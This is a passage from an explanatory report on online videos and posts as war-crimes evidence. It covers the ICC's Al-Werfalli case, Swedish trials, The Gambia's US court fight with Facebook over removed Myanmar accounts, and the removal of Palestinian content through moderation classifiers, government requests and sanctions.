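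Authorship was one question a trial would have had to settle. Bellingcat investigators found a copy of the July 2017 video on Facebook, apparently posted by an associate of Al-Werfalli. An associate has little motive to frame his own commander, which supports the video's authenticity. Trial judges would still have wanted to know who that person was, who had filmed the video, and whether anyone had edited the file before it was posted. Facebook's records would have held some of the answers, but Mehandru and Koenig note that platforms are reluctant to release such data without a formal legal process. The ICC judges did have data indicating that the July video may have been uploaded in the Benghazi area.

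The prosecution also had to establish when each killing happened. An upload date shows only that a killing happened by then, so the judges dated the earliest one "on or before 3 June 2016". In the July video, Al-Werfalli reads out the date of the execution, 17 July 2017. To date the other incidents, the prosecution would have needed shadows, weather records, metadata or a witness. An error of a few weeks might not have mattered much, because the conflict had been going on since 2011 and Al-Werfalli had held a command since at least December 2015.

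Bellingcat located the July killings from brief shots of high-rise buildings built by Chinese workers, and found the bloodstains on the sand in satellite images. This method works only when the footage shows something recognisable. One of the May killings took place in a room and one of the June killings in a desert area. In the warrant, the judges placed the seven incidents only "in Benghazi or surrounding areas".

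A clip may also leave out what came before and after it. In the July video, gunmen kill 18 people in four rows, and then a new segment shows two more being killed. Somebody had joined separate recordings, though this does not make either of them false. A defence lawyer could also have argued that a court had sentenced the men, because Al-Werfalli read from a paper he called a "Decree decision". The judges found no information that any legitimate court had tried them. The video of about 22 May shows the two victims in a cage before they are killed, which is good evidence that they were prisoners when they died.

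### The 2018 warrant: a gunman seen from behind

On 23 January 2018 two car bombs killed at least 30 people outside a mosque in Benghazi. The next day someone filmed a man in camouflage shooting ten kneeling, blindfolded prisoners in front of the same mosque while a crowd chanted. The video shows the gunman mainly from behind, and the judges accepted in the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018) that nobody could identify Al-Werfalli by his face.

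The judges considered authenticity and identity separately. To show that the video was authentic, the prosecutor had submitted a report by an independent institute, whose experts found no traces of forgery in the locations, weapons or people shown. A witness recognised the place and recalled the previous day's bombing. They concluded that the video had sufficient signs of authenticity "to be relied upon at this stage of the proceedings".

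The judges relied on evidence from outside the video to identify the gunman as Al-Werfalli. A spokesman for Haftar's army had announced that Al-Werfalli admitted the killings. A letter to the prosecutor, allegedly from Haftar, confirmed that Al-Werfalli had killed detained "terrorists" in reaction to the bombings, and a UN report supported the allegation. The gunman held his weapon in his left hand, as Al-Werfalli did in the earlier videos, but the judges did not list this among their reasons.

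A defence lawyer could have challenged this evidence on several points. The spokesman was only reporting a confession, and Haftar might have had an interest in blaming a subordinate. The UN report also gave the date as 25 January, not 24 January. The judges had enough for a warrant, but at trial the prosecution would probably have needed testimony from someone in that crowd who knew the gunman.

### How the case ended

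Haftar's military police had detained Al-Werfalli in August 2017, but he was reportedly free again by the end of November. He surrendered again in February 2018, and they reportedly released him a day later. The ICC judges decided that nobody in Libya was genuinely investigating him, so the ICC could keep the case. The military prosecutor had interviewed no witnesses to the mosque killings, although a large crowd had watched, and had ordered no forensic examination of the bodies. Later that year Al-Werfalli was again at large, according to International Justice Monitor's *ICC Suspect Al-Werfalli ‘Escapes’ from Prison in Libya* (2018).

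Unknown attackers reportedly killed Al-Werfalli in Benghazi on 24 March 2021. Libya never officially confirmed the death to the ICC, so the court's prosecutors again used social media as evidence. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution notification of the Death of Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022) cites condolences that the army's spokesman posted on Facebook, a video of a man who said he was in charge of the burial, and another of Al-Werfalli's mother vowing to seek justice. The ICC (2022) closed the case that June, and no trial court examined the execution videos.

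In August 2025 the ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2025) announced that judges had unsealed a warrant for Saif Suleiman Sneidel, an alleged close associate of Al-Werfalli in the same brigade. The judges had issued it in November 2020 over three executions with 23 victims. The dates of the executions and the number of victims match the killings in the videos of 3 June 2016, 19 June 2017 and 23 July 2017. Sneidel was still at large when the judges unsealed the warrant.

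### Two Swedish trials

In two Swedish cases over war crimes committed abroad, an execution film has been through a full trial.

The Stockholm District Court found that Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, had killed a soldier with an assault rifle during a 2012 execution. The New York Times published a video of the execution in September 2013, when he was already living in Sweden, according to *Sweden jails Syrian over regime soldiers' execution*. The platforms' records could refute his claim that the soldiers had first received a trial, which the video could not do.

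The other case concerns the Jordanian pilot whom the Islamic State group burned alive in a cage. Osama Krayem, a Swedish citizen already in prison for his part in the Paris and Brussels attacks, was the first person to stand trial for the killing, according to *Sweden jihadist jailed for life over Jordan pilot burned alive*. The Stockholm District Court gave him a life sentence for a grave war crime and a terrorist offence (*Conviction in a case concerning a grave war crime*, 2025), and the Svea Court of Appeal upheld it in October (*Conviction also in the Court of Appeal*, 2025).

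The court used events outside the film to date the killing between 24 December 2014, when the pilot's plane crashed, and 3 February 2015, when Islamic State published the film. The judges also found it proven that he died in Raqqa. They mention no forensic test of the file in their summary. There was less reason to suspect a fabrication than with an anonymous upload, because the killers had released the film as their own work and the pilot's capture was established independently.

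The film showed how the pilot died and that someone other than Krayem lit the fire. It also tied the killing to the war, because Islamic State presented the execution as revenge for the coalition's air strikes. The court found that Krayem had stood at the site, armed and in uniform, and had let himself be filmed. It convicted him as a perpetrator because he had guarded the pilot and helped bring him to the cage. The Swedish Security Service's *Life imprisonment for terrorist crimes* (2025) describes Krayem as masked, so his face on screen can hardly have been enough to identify him.

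Krayem denied intent, and no film could show what he knew or wanted. The judges therefore considered the elite force Liwa al-Sadiq, what people knew about Islamic State when he joined it, his Facebook activity, the film's significance and his conduct afterwards.

Neither man is reported to have argued in his defence that the film was fake. The two trials therefore show how much a court can do with footage that both sides treat as real, but they reveal very little about how it would handle a serious allegation of forgery.

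### Would such cases fail without the footage?

Alexa Koenig, then head of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, told BuzzFeed that video from Facebook was "at the very heart" of the Al-Werfalli case and that without it the case "would fall apart". She was probably right about the 2017 warrant. The prosecutor also had witness interviews, but the judges relied almost entirely on the videos to describe the killings. Many of the victims were hooded and unidentified, so witness statements alone probably could not have established 33 deaths and Al-Werfalli's part in each.

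Without the video, the case for the 2018 warrant would have been weaker, but the judges might still have issued it because other evidence named the killer. They could not have named him from the video alone.

Another Libyan case relies mainly on witnesses. Khaled Mohamed Ali El Hishri, whom Germany arrested in July 2025, is accused of crimes in detention facilities. In the ICC (2026) decision on the charges against him, the judges wrote that the core of the prosecution's evidence was the testimony of 63 people, 47 of them former detainees. Guards decide who may film inside a prison, but many prisoners survive to testify, whereas Al-Werfalli's men filmed their own crimes and left few survivors. How much a case depends on footage therefore varies with the kind of crime.

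Witness testimony has problems too. According to Mehandru and Koenig, the ICC prosecutor's office found that someone may have interfered with witnesses in eight of the court's first nine cases. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the judges found nine of 36 witnesses not credible after evidence that intermediaries for the prosecution may have coached them. Julian Nicholls, a senior trial lawyer at the ICC, told BuzzFeed that video "can't be cross-examined" and can't forget or take a bribe. He considered this a strength, at least for authenticated footage. A defence lawyer might reply that because video can't be cross-examined, the court needs a witness who can answer questions about how it was made. Mehandru and Koenig call a combination of physical, documentary and witness evidence the gold standard.

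In Sweden, prosecutors accused a Syrian man of taking part in Islamic State's public killings and the display of a body in the town of Al-Sawana in 2015. The evidence listed in the Blekinge District Court's *Judgment* (2024) includes nine witnesses, photographs, image comparisons and UN reports, but no video of the crimes. The court acquitted him. A video might have led to his conviction or shown that he was not there, so the case is a reason to be cautious about strong claims either way.

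Koenig's claim concerned the footage, which survived the removal of the posts. By the time YouTube began removing the execution videos in late 2017, the ICC had its own copies, because its analysts had been monitoring Libyan social media as events happened. YouTube also removed copies that Bellingcat had uploaded with explanations. The takedowns hampered outside investigators but came too late to affect the warrant. Nicholls was more worried about cases that the court takes up after a video has disappeared from the platforms.

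## Facebook's removed Myanmar accounts and The Gambia's request for them

Facebook removed the Myanmar posts from public view before any court asked for them, but kept them on its servers. The Gambia wanted them as evidence that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. It spent more than three years in a US court trying to get them.

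The Gambia sought what officials and soldiers had posted and written about the Rohingya, under their own names or through fake pages. Little of this material was footage of killings. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group in whole or in part, and the posts could help show that intent because a film of a burning village does not show why soldiers set fire to it.

### What Facebook removed and what it kept

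UN investigators found that Facebook was the main, and perhaps the only, platform for online news in Myanmar, and that officials had used it for a hate campaign against Muslims. Judge Zia Faruqui repeats one of their examples in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. On 1 June 2012 Zaw Htay, the president's spokesman, wrote on his personal account that armed "Rohingya terrorists" were crossing the border and that troops would "completely destroy them". He added: "We don't want to hear any humanitarian or human rights excuses." Violence broke out in Rakhine State a week later. The post later disappeared, but the investigators had its text. They thought it equated the Rohingya population with terrorists, but a defence lawyer could reply that "them" meant only the armed men. Officials' private messages might settle such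 a question better than a public post.

Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations in October 2016 and started a second wave in August 2017, when more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 28 August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the military's television network. It also removed a larger number of pages for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for networks that mislead people about who runs them. Facebook (2018) announced two more rounds of removals before the end of the year.

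| Date in 2018 | Removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 52 pages, 18 accounts, 1 Instagram account | Almost 12 million |
| 15 October | 13 pages, 10 accounts | About 1.35 million |
| 18 December | 425 pages, 17 groups, 135 accounts, 15 Instagram accounts | About 2.5 million for the pages |

Facebook removed 484 of these 490 pages because of who secretly ran them, and the other six because they belonged to someone it had banned. The company credited its own investigation, helped in October by information from The New York Times, and did not mention a classifier. Many of the pages looked harmless, with names such as "Beauty and Classic" and "Let's Laugh Casually", and a copy of one would prove very little in court unless somebody could show that the military was behind it. Facebook had worked that out from data that only it held. An outside group could have archived every post, as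 the Syrian Archive did with YouTube videos, and still have been unable to prove the connection.

In its August announcement, Facebook said it was "preserving data, including content" from what it had removed, and gave no end date. It later told the US court that it routinely keeps removed material in case a user appeals successfully. It had kept the Myanmar copies partly in case an international body lawfully required them.

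### Why The Gambia went to a US court

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019. The court had no power over Facebook, and The Gambia, as a litigant in a civil dispute, could not use a warrant as police can.

Section 1782, a US federal statute, offered a partial substitute. Opinio Juris' *The Republic of The Gambia v Facebook, Inc* (2020) explains that it lets US courts compel people or companies in their district to provide testimony or documents for use in a foreign or international tribunal, if the applicant is an "interested person". The judge may still refuse. Judges consider whether the company is a party to the foreign case, whether the tribunal would be receptive to the evidence, whether the applicant is getting around the tribunal's own rules, and whether the request is too intrusive or burdensome.

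In an application on 8 June 2020, The Gambia asked for 12 categories of documents and communications from accounts linked to Myanmar officials, the records of Facebook's investigation, and testimony from a company representative.

### The Stored Communications Act

Facebook (2020) replied that it was willing to help hold perpetrators in Myanmar to account, but The Gambia was asking it to break a federal criminal law. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect email and similar messages, which neither the constitution nor existing statutes clearly covered. Under the Act, a company that carries messages for the public may not knowingly disclose their contents to anyone while it holds them in "electronic storage".

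The ban has exceptions, including one for consent by the person who wrote the message. US authorities can also compel disclosure by following the Act's procedures. A civil subpoena cannot override the ban, even when a court issues it under section 1782. In principle, then, an American prosecutor could have obtained messages that a state suing over genocide could not.

The Act defines electronic storage as either temporary storage on the way to the recipient or storage "for purposes of backup protection". The Myanmar messages had arrived years earlier, so the case depended on whether Facebook was keeping the deleted accounts as a backup, which the Act would protect.

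The Gambia also argued that Myanmar's officials were not "users" under the Act, because a government and its agents were not "persons or entities" and because Facebook had never authorised them to use its service to plan a genocide. The authorisation argument would have kept ordinary people's accounts protected while allowing disclosure of the military's. But to accept it, a US judge would have had to decide that the officials were planning a genocide before The Gambia could see the evidence meant to prove it.

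### The September order

Faruqui, a magistrate judge (a junior federal judge) to whom the district judge had referred the application, granted most of it on 22 September 2021. According to a digest by the law firm Sidley, he rejected The Gambia's argument about users, because the Act covers "any person or entity", but agreed that the deleted accounts were not in electronic storage. Facebook had deleted the originals, so the copies it retained were the only record and could not be backups. He also held that the Act protects messages that a company handles as a mail or parcel service would, and that Facebook was acting as a moderator when it deleted the accounts.

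Faruqui then gave a narrower reason that did not depend on the meaning of "backup". Someone who posts publicly consents to disclosure, and much of the requested material had been public until Facebook took it down. The pages had reached nearly 12 million followers, and the people behind them had wanted as large an audience as possible.

Faruqui rejected Facebook's complaint that the request was too burdensome. The Gambia had named the people and pages it was interested in, and Facebook had publicly advertised its ability to review content in Burmese. The company wanted to limit the search to material from 2016 onwards, but he let The Gambia go back to 2012, the year of Zaw Htay's post. He also ordered Facebook to produce the records of its internal investigation, except for legally privileged ones. He refused the request for testimony because it would add little to the documents.

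### The December ruling

Facebook objected, warning of the consequences for privacy, national security and human rights, while The Gambia accused it of trying to "bury evidence of genocidal intent", according to Law360's abstracts of the filings. By the time District Judge James Boasberg heard the objections in November, the company had agreed to hand over public posts and their metadata, so he had to decide only about private pages and messages.

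Boasberg ruled for Facebook on 3 December in *Republic of The Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. As far as he and the parties knew, no court had considered the question before. He relied on dictionaries, which define a backup as a copy or a reserve, and saw no requirement that the original still exist. With email there is hardly an original anyway, because the recipient only ever gets a copy. He also cited a 1986 congressional report whose drafters expected mail systems to keep copies of messages that a subscriber had thrown away, and wanted the law to protect those copies. Boasberg reasoned that it would be odd if a message stayed private when its owner deleted it but lost protection when the company did.

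Boasberg's factual basis was less secure. The retained material had stayed on the same servers, in the same place and format. Boasberg called it a duplicate, but it could equally be described as the original with public access switched off. Ordinary usage is probably closer to Faruqui's reading here. Boasberg's argument about the consequences was better. If removal ended the protection, Facebook would have an "on/off switch" for the Act and could distribute anybody's messages after closing their account.

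Under the ruling, the law barred Facebook from giving the messages to The Gambia because Facebook had kept them to prevent their loss, even though one purpose of keeping them was to produce them to an international body. Preservation orders, which European law provides for, would not have helped, since Facebook had erased nothing. An evidence locker run by a US company might face the same ban on disclosing private messages.

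Boasberg set aside only the part of Faruqui's order that covered private material, and left the parties to negotiate the scope of the request and the question of testimony. The Gambia asked him to reconsider its argument about users, and he refused in March 2022 (Mealey's, 2022). In January 2023 he approved an agreement that partly resolved the dispute over posts and investigation documents (Mealey's, 2023). The parties agreed to close the case that August (*Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar’s Acts Of Genocide*, 2023). In February 2023, Meta (2023) had mentioned only "disclosures of public information to The Gambia", so The Gambia probably never received the private messages.

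### Would other governments have gained the same access?

Suppose an exiled journalist runs a Facebook page, and supporters of her government mass-report it until Facebook removes it, a tactic that both sides in Syria used against each other's videos. The government then charges her with terrorism at home and applies to a US court for her private messages. If Facebook is in the court's district, the application meets all the conditions of section 1782, which also covers criminal investigations before any formal accusation.

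The Act forbids disclosure under Boasberg's ruling but not under Faruqui's reading, which leaves the journalist to rely on the judge's discretion. A judge would probably refuse disclosure in a blatant case. But the government would present its case as an ordinary terrorism prosecution, and the judge might never hear from the journalist.

Voluntary disclosure is the larger danger. The Act bans disclosure to anyone, with or without a court case, so if its protection ended when an account was removed, it would not stop Facebook from giving the user's messages to a government that asked for them. Techdirt's *Bizarre Magistrate Judge Ruling* criticised the September order on similar grounds. Faruqui thought the loss of privacy was minimal given the kind of content The Gambia had requested. That was true of the Myanmar military's propaganda pages, but his definition of a backup would have applied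 to every account that Facebook removes.

The objection therefore succeeds against that definition, but it is much weaker against his argument from consent, which covers only what people chose to publish. The same principle appears in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *Meta Platforms v DC* (2023), a case brought by an American local government. The trial court had held that Meta could disclose public posts under the consent exception, and therefore had to do so when it received a valid subpoena. The boundary between public and private posts is not always clear, because a nominally private group may have so many members that it is effectively public.

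Even disclosing public pages carries a risk, because Facebook agreed to include metadata. The Gambia needed this kind of data to connect an entertainment page with the army. The journalist's government could use the same data to find out who runs an anonymous page.

In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge to Facebook*, the law professor Orin Kerr said the September order showed that higher courts and Congress need to update the Act. Congress could, for instance, add an exception for international courts and UN investigators, with a US judge checking each request. The exception would exclude the journalist's government, because it is prosecuting her in its own courts. Any state with a case at the International Court of Justice could still use the exception, whatever its record at home.

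### What the UN investigators received

Facebook kept some of the removed content at the request of the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar. By December 2021 it had sent the mechanism 13 batches totaling about 1.5 million pages and was discussing further requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

Facebook had suggested that The Gambia get its evidence from the mechanism instead of suing. Faruqui disagreed because the company, relying on its own reading of the consent exception, had given the mechanism only limited public postings. Those postings could still have amounted to 1.5 million pages, since the public posts and comments on a few popular Facebook pages could fill a great many sheets. The total also doesn't show how much of the material concerned the Rohingya. Meta described these disclosures as voluntary, so the company decided what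 the investigators would see.

The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar supplies information and analysis to both Myanmar and The Gambia in the genocide case. According to its *Q&A The Gambia v. Myanmar public hearings* (2026), it shares information only with the provider's informed consent and only if nobody is put at risk. If that rule applies to companies too, Facebook could also stop the mechanism from passing on data the company had provided.

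Public posts were still useful. The Gambia relied on the mechanism's analysis to argue that the military had deliberately spread hate speech on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

### The judgment of November 2026

The International Court of Justice heard the case from 12 to 29 January 2026. The Gambia's lawyers spent part of the hearings on the military's fake accounts. They also cited a video posted on Facebook in August 2017 in which, they argued, a soldier encouraged genocidal violence (UN News, *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears*, 2026).

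On 19 November the judges ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The court had never held a state responsible for genocide. The judgment is final. Myanmar's government called it unfair and a "great disappointment", according to the AFP report *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

The judges of the International Court of Justice examined a "Facebook Military Network" of 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that 36 of these pages carried more than 10,000 items of hate speech between July and December 2017. The judges treated the campaign as circumstantial evidence of intent, one of ten such factors in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), which also include sexual violence, the targeting of children and the burning of villages.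 The posts supported the finding of genocide, but the judges might well have reached it without them.

The private messages could have mattered more, because the court was divided over intent. Judges may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if there is no other reasonable explanation for it. The majority was "fully convinced". According to the guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them. Messages between commanders might have persuaded some of the six or helped Myanmar's defence. Nobody outside Facebook can say whether the removed accounts contained such messages, or which side they would have helped.

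The Gambia lost its claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, by 14 votes to one. The judges were not satisfied that the people behind the posts had the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya, or that the posts directly called for genocide. Private discussions among those who ran the pages might have revealed their intent, but whether a public post directly called for genocide depended on its wording.

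Myanmar must now investigate the suspects and, if warranted, prosecute them. A court trying an individual officer would have to establish what that officer knew and wanted, so private messages could matter even more in such a trial than they did in the case against the state.

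## Palestinian footage: classifiers, government requests and sanctions

Facebook announced its reasons when it removed the Myanmar military's pages, but Palestinians whose posts disappear often get a wrong reason or none. Posts can disappear because software misclassifies a picture, Israeli officials request a takedown, or a company closes an account because its owner is under US sanctions. These causes sometimes reinforce each other, but they need different remedies. People who write about the losses tend to describe a single campaign. Mondoweiss' *YouTube and big tech censorship threatens global accountability, Palestinian rights groups say* (2025), for example, treats all three as one "wider pattern of mass digital censorship".

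### Hospital photographs removed as sexual content

On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war in Gaza, an explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza City killed or wounded hundreds of people. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike, while the Israeli military blamed a misfired rocket from the Palestinian armed group Islamic Jihad. Because the cause was disputed almost at once, any picture of the scene was potential evidence.

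Biddle (2023) reported in *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It’s Too Sexual*, published the day after the bombing, that Instagram and Facebook had blocked some users from posting an image reportedly taken at the hospital. The platforms told them it broke the rules on sexual content or nudity. A person who had seen the picture would be unlikely to give that reason, so a classifier probably made the decision. Blasts and emergency treatment often leave the injured partly undressed, and a model trained to detect nudity may have flagged the bare skin without recognizing the wounds, though this is only a guess.

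The software that removed Syrian war videos had a harder task, because the same footage could be propaganda on one channel and documentation on another. The hospital picture would not have been pornography on any channel, so a model that recognised the scene would have classified it correctly without knowing who posted it.

How often such mistakes lead to a takedown also depends on the confidence threshold for automated moderation. Ahmad Qadi of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, told Mondoweiss that platforms had lowered that threshold for Arabic content from 80 per cent to 25. If a model's scores were accurate probabilities, three out of four posts that scored exactly 25 per cent would break no rule. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* reports that even before the war, in 2022, an audit commissioned by Meta found that the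 company wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content.

7amleh documented 507 removals and account restrictions affecting Palestinians in 2024. The total covers every kind of post and does not distinguish between causes, so it cannot be used to estimate how much evidence the software removed.

### Israeli requests to Meta

Israel's Office of the State Attorney sends complaints to social media companies on behalf of the country's security agencies. Some of its requests to Meta claimed only that a post broke Meta's own rules, not that it broke Israeli law. Such requests need no court order. The user presumably gets an ordinary notice about a rule violation and never learns that a government was involved.

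The office claimed a compliance rate of 92 per cent for 2023. In April 2025 the investigative outlet Drop Site News published internal Meta data from whistleblowers that put the rate at 94 per cent since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. When asked about such requests, Meta says it assesses every report against its policies, whoever sends it.

A rate of 94 per cent would be justified if the office reported only open calls for murder, but alarming if it reported criticism of Israel, and only someone who could read the requests alongside the posts could tell which. The Intercept saw some of the requests and found that Israel had reused the same wording about the 7 October attack in complaints about the Gaza war and, later, about the war with Iran. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, said this suggested that Israeli officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully".

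*Report alleges Meta facilitated Israeli-led crackdown on pro-Palestinian content; inc. co. response*, a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says over 30 million posts were removed, suppressed or banned as a result of the alleged crackdown. Most of them were probably copies or similar posts that Meta's software found after a request, since a prosecutor's office can hardly have listed 30 million posts one by one. If so, a single wrong decision could have affected a very large number of posts. But the total includes posts that stayed online with a smaller audience, and it does not separate out those that showed killings or destroyed homes.

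The records that The Intercept published in June 2026 concern the war with Iran, not atrocity footage, so they do not fill this gap. Israel had asked Meta to remove posts that supported Iranian attacks, shared Iranian military propaganda or mourned Ali Khamenei, Iran's assassinated leader. Meta granted some of the requests but did not answer when asked how many.

Some of the Iranian material is closer to evidence. Israel flagged pictures of missile impacts, and according to one source it also lobbied Meta for a general rule against images of war damage on Israeli territory. Meta had so far declined, the source said. Israeli journalists already need military approval to document missile impacts. An army has reason to want such a rule, because pictures of an impact can help the enemy correct its aim. But the rule would also remove residents' videos of the damage from an Iranian missile that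 struck a residential area in the Israeli town of Arad that March, and those videos might one day help prove a crime against Israelis.

### YouTube deletes three channels

On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorises sanctions on ICC officials and on foreigners who work with the court. The order refers to the court's arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 4 September the US secretary of state used the order to sanction three Palestinian human rights organisations: Al-Haq in the West Bank, and the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights in Gaza. The stated reason was that they had taken part in ICC efforts to investigate or prosecute Israelis without Israel's consent.

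YouTube deleted the Palestinian Centre's channel in early October, Al-Haq's on 3 October and Al Mezan's on 7 October. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 videos on the three channels. The videos included an analysis of the killing of the Palestinian American journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, testimony from Palestinians who said Israeli forces had tortured them, and a documentary about children killed by an Israeli strike on a beach.

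YouTube gave the groups and the press different explanations. Its message to Al-Haq referred to content that "violates our guidelines", and it also told the Palestinian Centre of a breach of the Community Guidelines. When The Intercept asked, YouTube confirmed that, after a review, it had deleted the accounts because of the sanctions. A spokesperson said Google was "committed to compliance with applicable sanctions and trade compliance laws". Anyone who relied on the notices would have attributed the removal of these 700 videos to content moderation.

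Copies of the groups' videos on other YouTube channels stayed online, which supports the second explanation. YouTube therefore objected to the account holders, and no one needed to watch the videos to delete them.

YouTube had also closed the account of Addameer, a Palestinian prisoners' rights group, earlier in 2025. The US Treasury designated Addameer under its terrorism sanctions in June, and YouTube closed the account after UK Lawyers for Israel, an advocacy group, pointed out the sanctions. The mailing list service Mailchimp deleted Al-Haq's account in September.

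### Does US law require the deletion?

Trump's order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress limited that power in the U.S. Code section *Presidential authorities*, under which a president may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format, including films, photographs and tapes. Katherine Gallagher of the Center for Constitutional Rights, a US legal organisation, told The Intercept that the exemption covers documents and videos like those YouTube deleted.

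The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers the sanctions, accepts that the exemption for informational material applies to them, and its *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) repeat the exemption. But they also define property to include "services of any nature whatsoever", and Americans may not provide services to a sanctioned organisation. A video is clearly informational material, but a YouTube channel is also a service that includes storage, an account and sometimes advertising income.

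The word "indirectly" in the exemption favours the Palestinian groups, because a ban on hosting a film is an effective way to stop its import. A government lawyer could reply that the exemption protects moving a film across a border, but not storing it free for its owner for years. YouTube could have avoided much of this dispute by blocking payments and new uploads while leaving the old videos up.

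Companies have interpreted sanctions law differently. In 2020 four US senators demanded that Twitter close the accounts of Khamenei and Iran's foreign minister, who were under sanctions. Twitter refused, relying on the information exemption. Instagram cited sanctions law when it took down posts by Iranians who had praised Qassem Soleimani, a general killed by a US drone. The law firm Curtis (2024), which describes both cases, thinks that OFAC has since moved closer to Twitter's view. OFAC had told the organisers of a conference in Beirut that giving a platform to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, would be a prohibited service. The organisers sued, and in November 2024 OFAC conceded that including sanctioned speakers was not a prohibited service in the circumstances they had described.

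Curtis expected social media companies to be relieved. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, was more cautious, because OFAC had answered one organiser about one event and had not relied on the information exemption. In December 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, announced that American scholars who wanted to host Francesca Albanese, the UN expert on the Palestinian territories who is under US sanctions, had received a similar answer that hosting her speech was "not prohibited". These answers make YouTube's position harder to defend, but none concerns a permanent video channel.

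YouTube's incentive to delete is clearer than the law. An American who wilfully violates the order risks up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The statute also protects anyone who acts in good faith to comply with the order from liability, so a lawsuit by Al-Haq over the deletion would probably fail. A company therefore takes almost no legal risk by deleting a lawful channel, but some by keeping it. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026) makes the general point that fear and internal company policies end relationships even where the activity appears legal. Asking OFAC, as the conference organisers did, would have been the cautious course, but The Intercept's article mentions no such request by YouTube.

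### What survives, and what has happened since

Some of the deleted videos survive on Facebook, on Vimeo and in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. No full index of the channels' videos exists, and many of the videos do not seem to be available anywhere else online. EUSEE's *YouTube removes hundreds of videos from Palestinian organisations*, a civil society alert, calls the removal permanent, but Google did not say in its published statement whether it has erased the files.

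The damage to future trials is also uncertain. Many of the videos were edited investigations and documentaries, and the original recordings would usually matter more to a court. The groups had submitted much of their work to the ICC, so it may hold some of the material. Survivors' testimony is harder to replace, because a witness may die or be unable to repeat it. The public also lost the official copies that it could have used to check disputed clips, at a time when some people dismiss real Palestinian victims as AI creations.

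Sanctions also obstruct the usual remedy of having someone else keep a copy. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the sanctions have prevented it and other American organisations from working with the Palestinian groups on documentation. An American archive that offered to store Al-Haq's original files might be providing a prohibited service. Al-Haq has lost its bank accounts and its American staff, and is looking for hosts outside the United States. The ICC has also begun to explore non-American providers.

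Several lawsuits challenge the sanctions. In July 2026 the advocacy group Democracy for the Arab World Now and a second organisation sued in New York, arguing that the sanctions prevent them from working with Albanese and the three Palestinian groups (The Intercept's *Trump’s Sanctions Against the ICC Are Unconstitutional, Rights Groups Say* (2026)). Human Rights Watch and three other organisations filed a suit on 11 August asking the court to strike down the whole sanctions regime.

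Earlier rulings had favoured Americans who wanted to assist the ICC, according to ASU College of Law. Foreigners may have less protection. In June 2026 a federal appeals court let the government enforce its sanctions on Albanese while an appeal continues (D.C. Circuit, 2026). One judge, Gregory Katsas, wrote that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech "does not extend to the speech of aliens abroad". If other judges agree, Al-Haq could not rely on the First Amendment. The exemption for information would still be available, because it covers material from any country and does not depend on the speaker's constitutional rights.

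On 14 October 2026 the sanctions were still in place, and Front Line Defenders still described testimonies as missing from YouTube. Even a complete victory in court would not oblige YouTube to restore the channels, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

### Which removals better software would prevent

If Meta and YouTube had an image classifier that never made mistakes, the hospital photographs would have stayed up. The low threshold for Arabic would also do much less harm, because such a classifier would rarely give a harmless post a middling score.

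The same classifier could help Meta reject unfounded government requests, but only if Meta's rules were fair and the company wanted to check the requests. Some of the Iranian posts probably did break the rules. Meta lists Iran's Revolutionary Guard as a dangerous organisation and forbids many kinds of praise for it, but has no equivalent ban for the US or Israeli military. More accurate software would therefore remove more posts praising the Guard. Meta insiders told Drop Site News that the company was training a new moderation model on past takedowns, including those Israel had requested. A model trained on wrongly granted requests would repeat the mistakes and still score well in tests based on the same decisions.

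No classifier would have kept the three YouTube channels online, because YouTube removed them without judging their videos. OFAC could remove most of the legal risk by confirming in writing that American companies may host existing videos by sanctioned groups. Until it does, a company that keeps such a channel online relies on the exemption at its own risk, as Twitter did in 2020.

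## El Fasher: killings filmed by the killers, and fakes that helped deny them

The killers filmed most of the footage of the killings in El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur in western Sudan. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) captured the army's main base there on 26 October 2025, after an 18-month siege. The RSF is a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed, the militias that carried out ethnic killings in Darfur twenty years earlier, and has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023.

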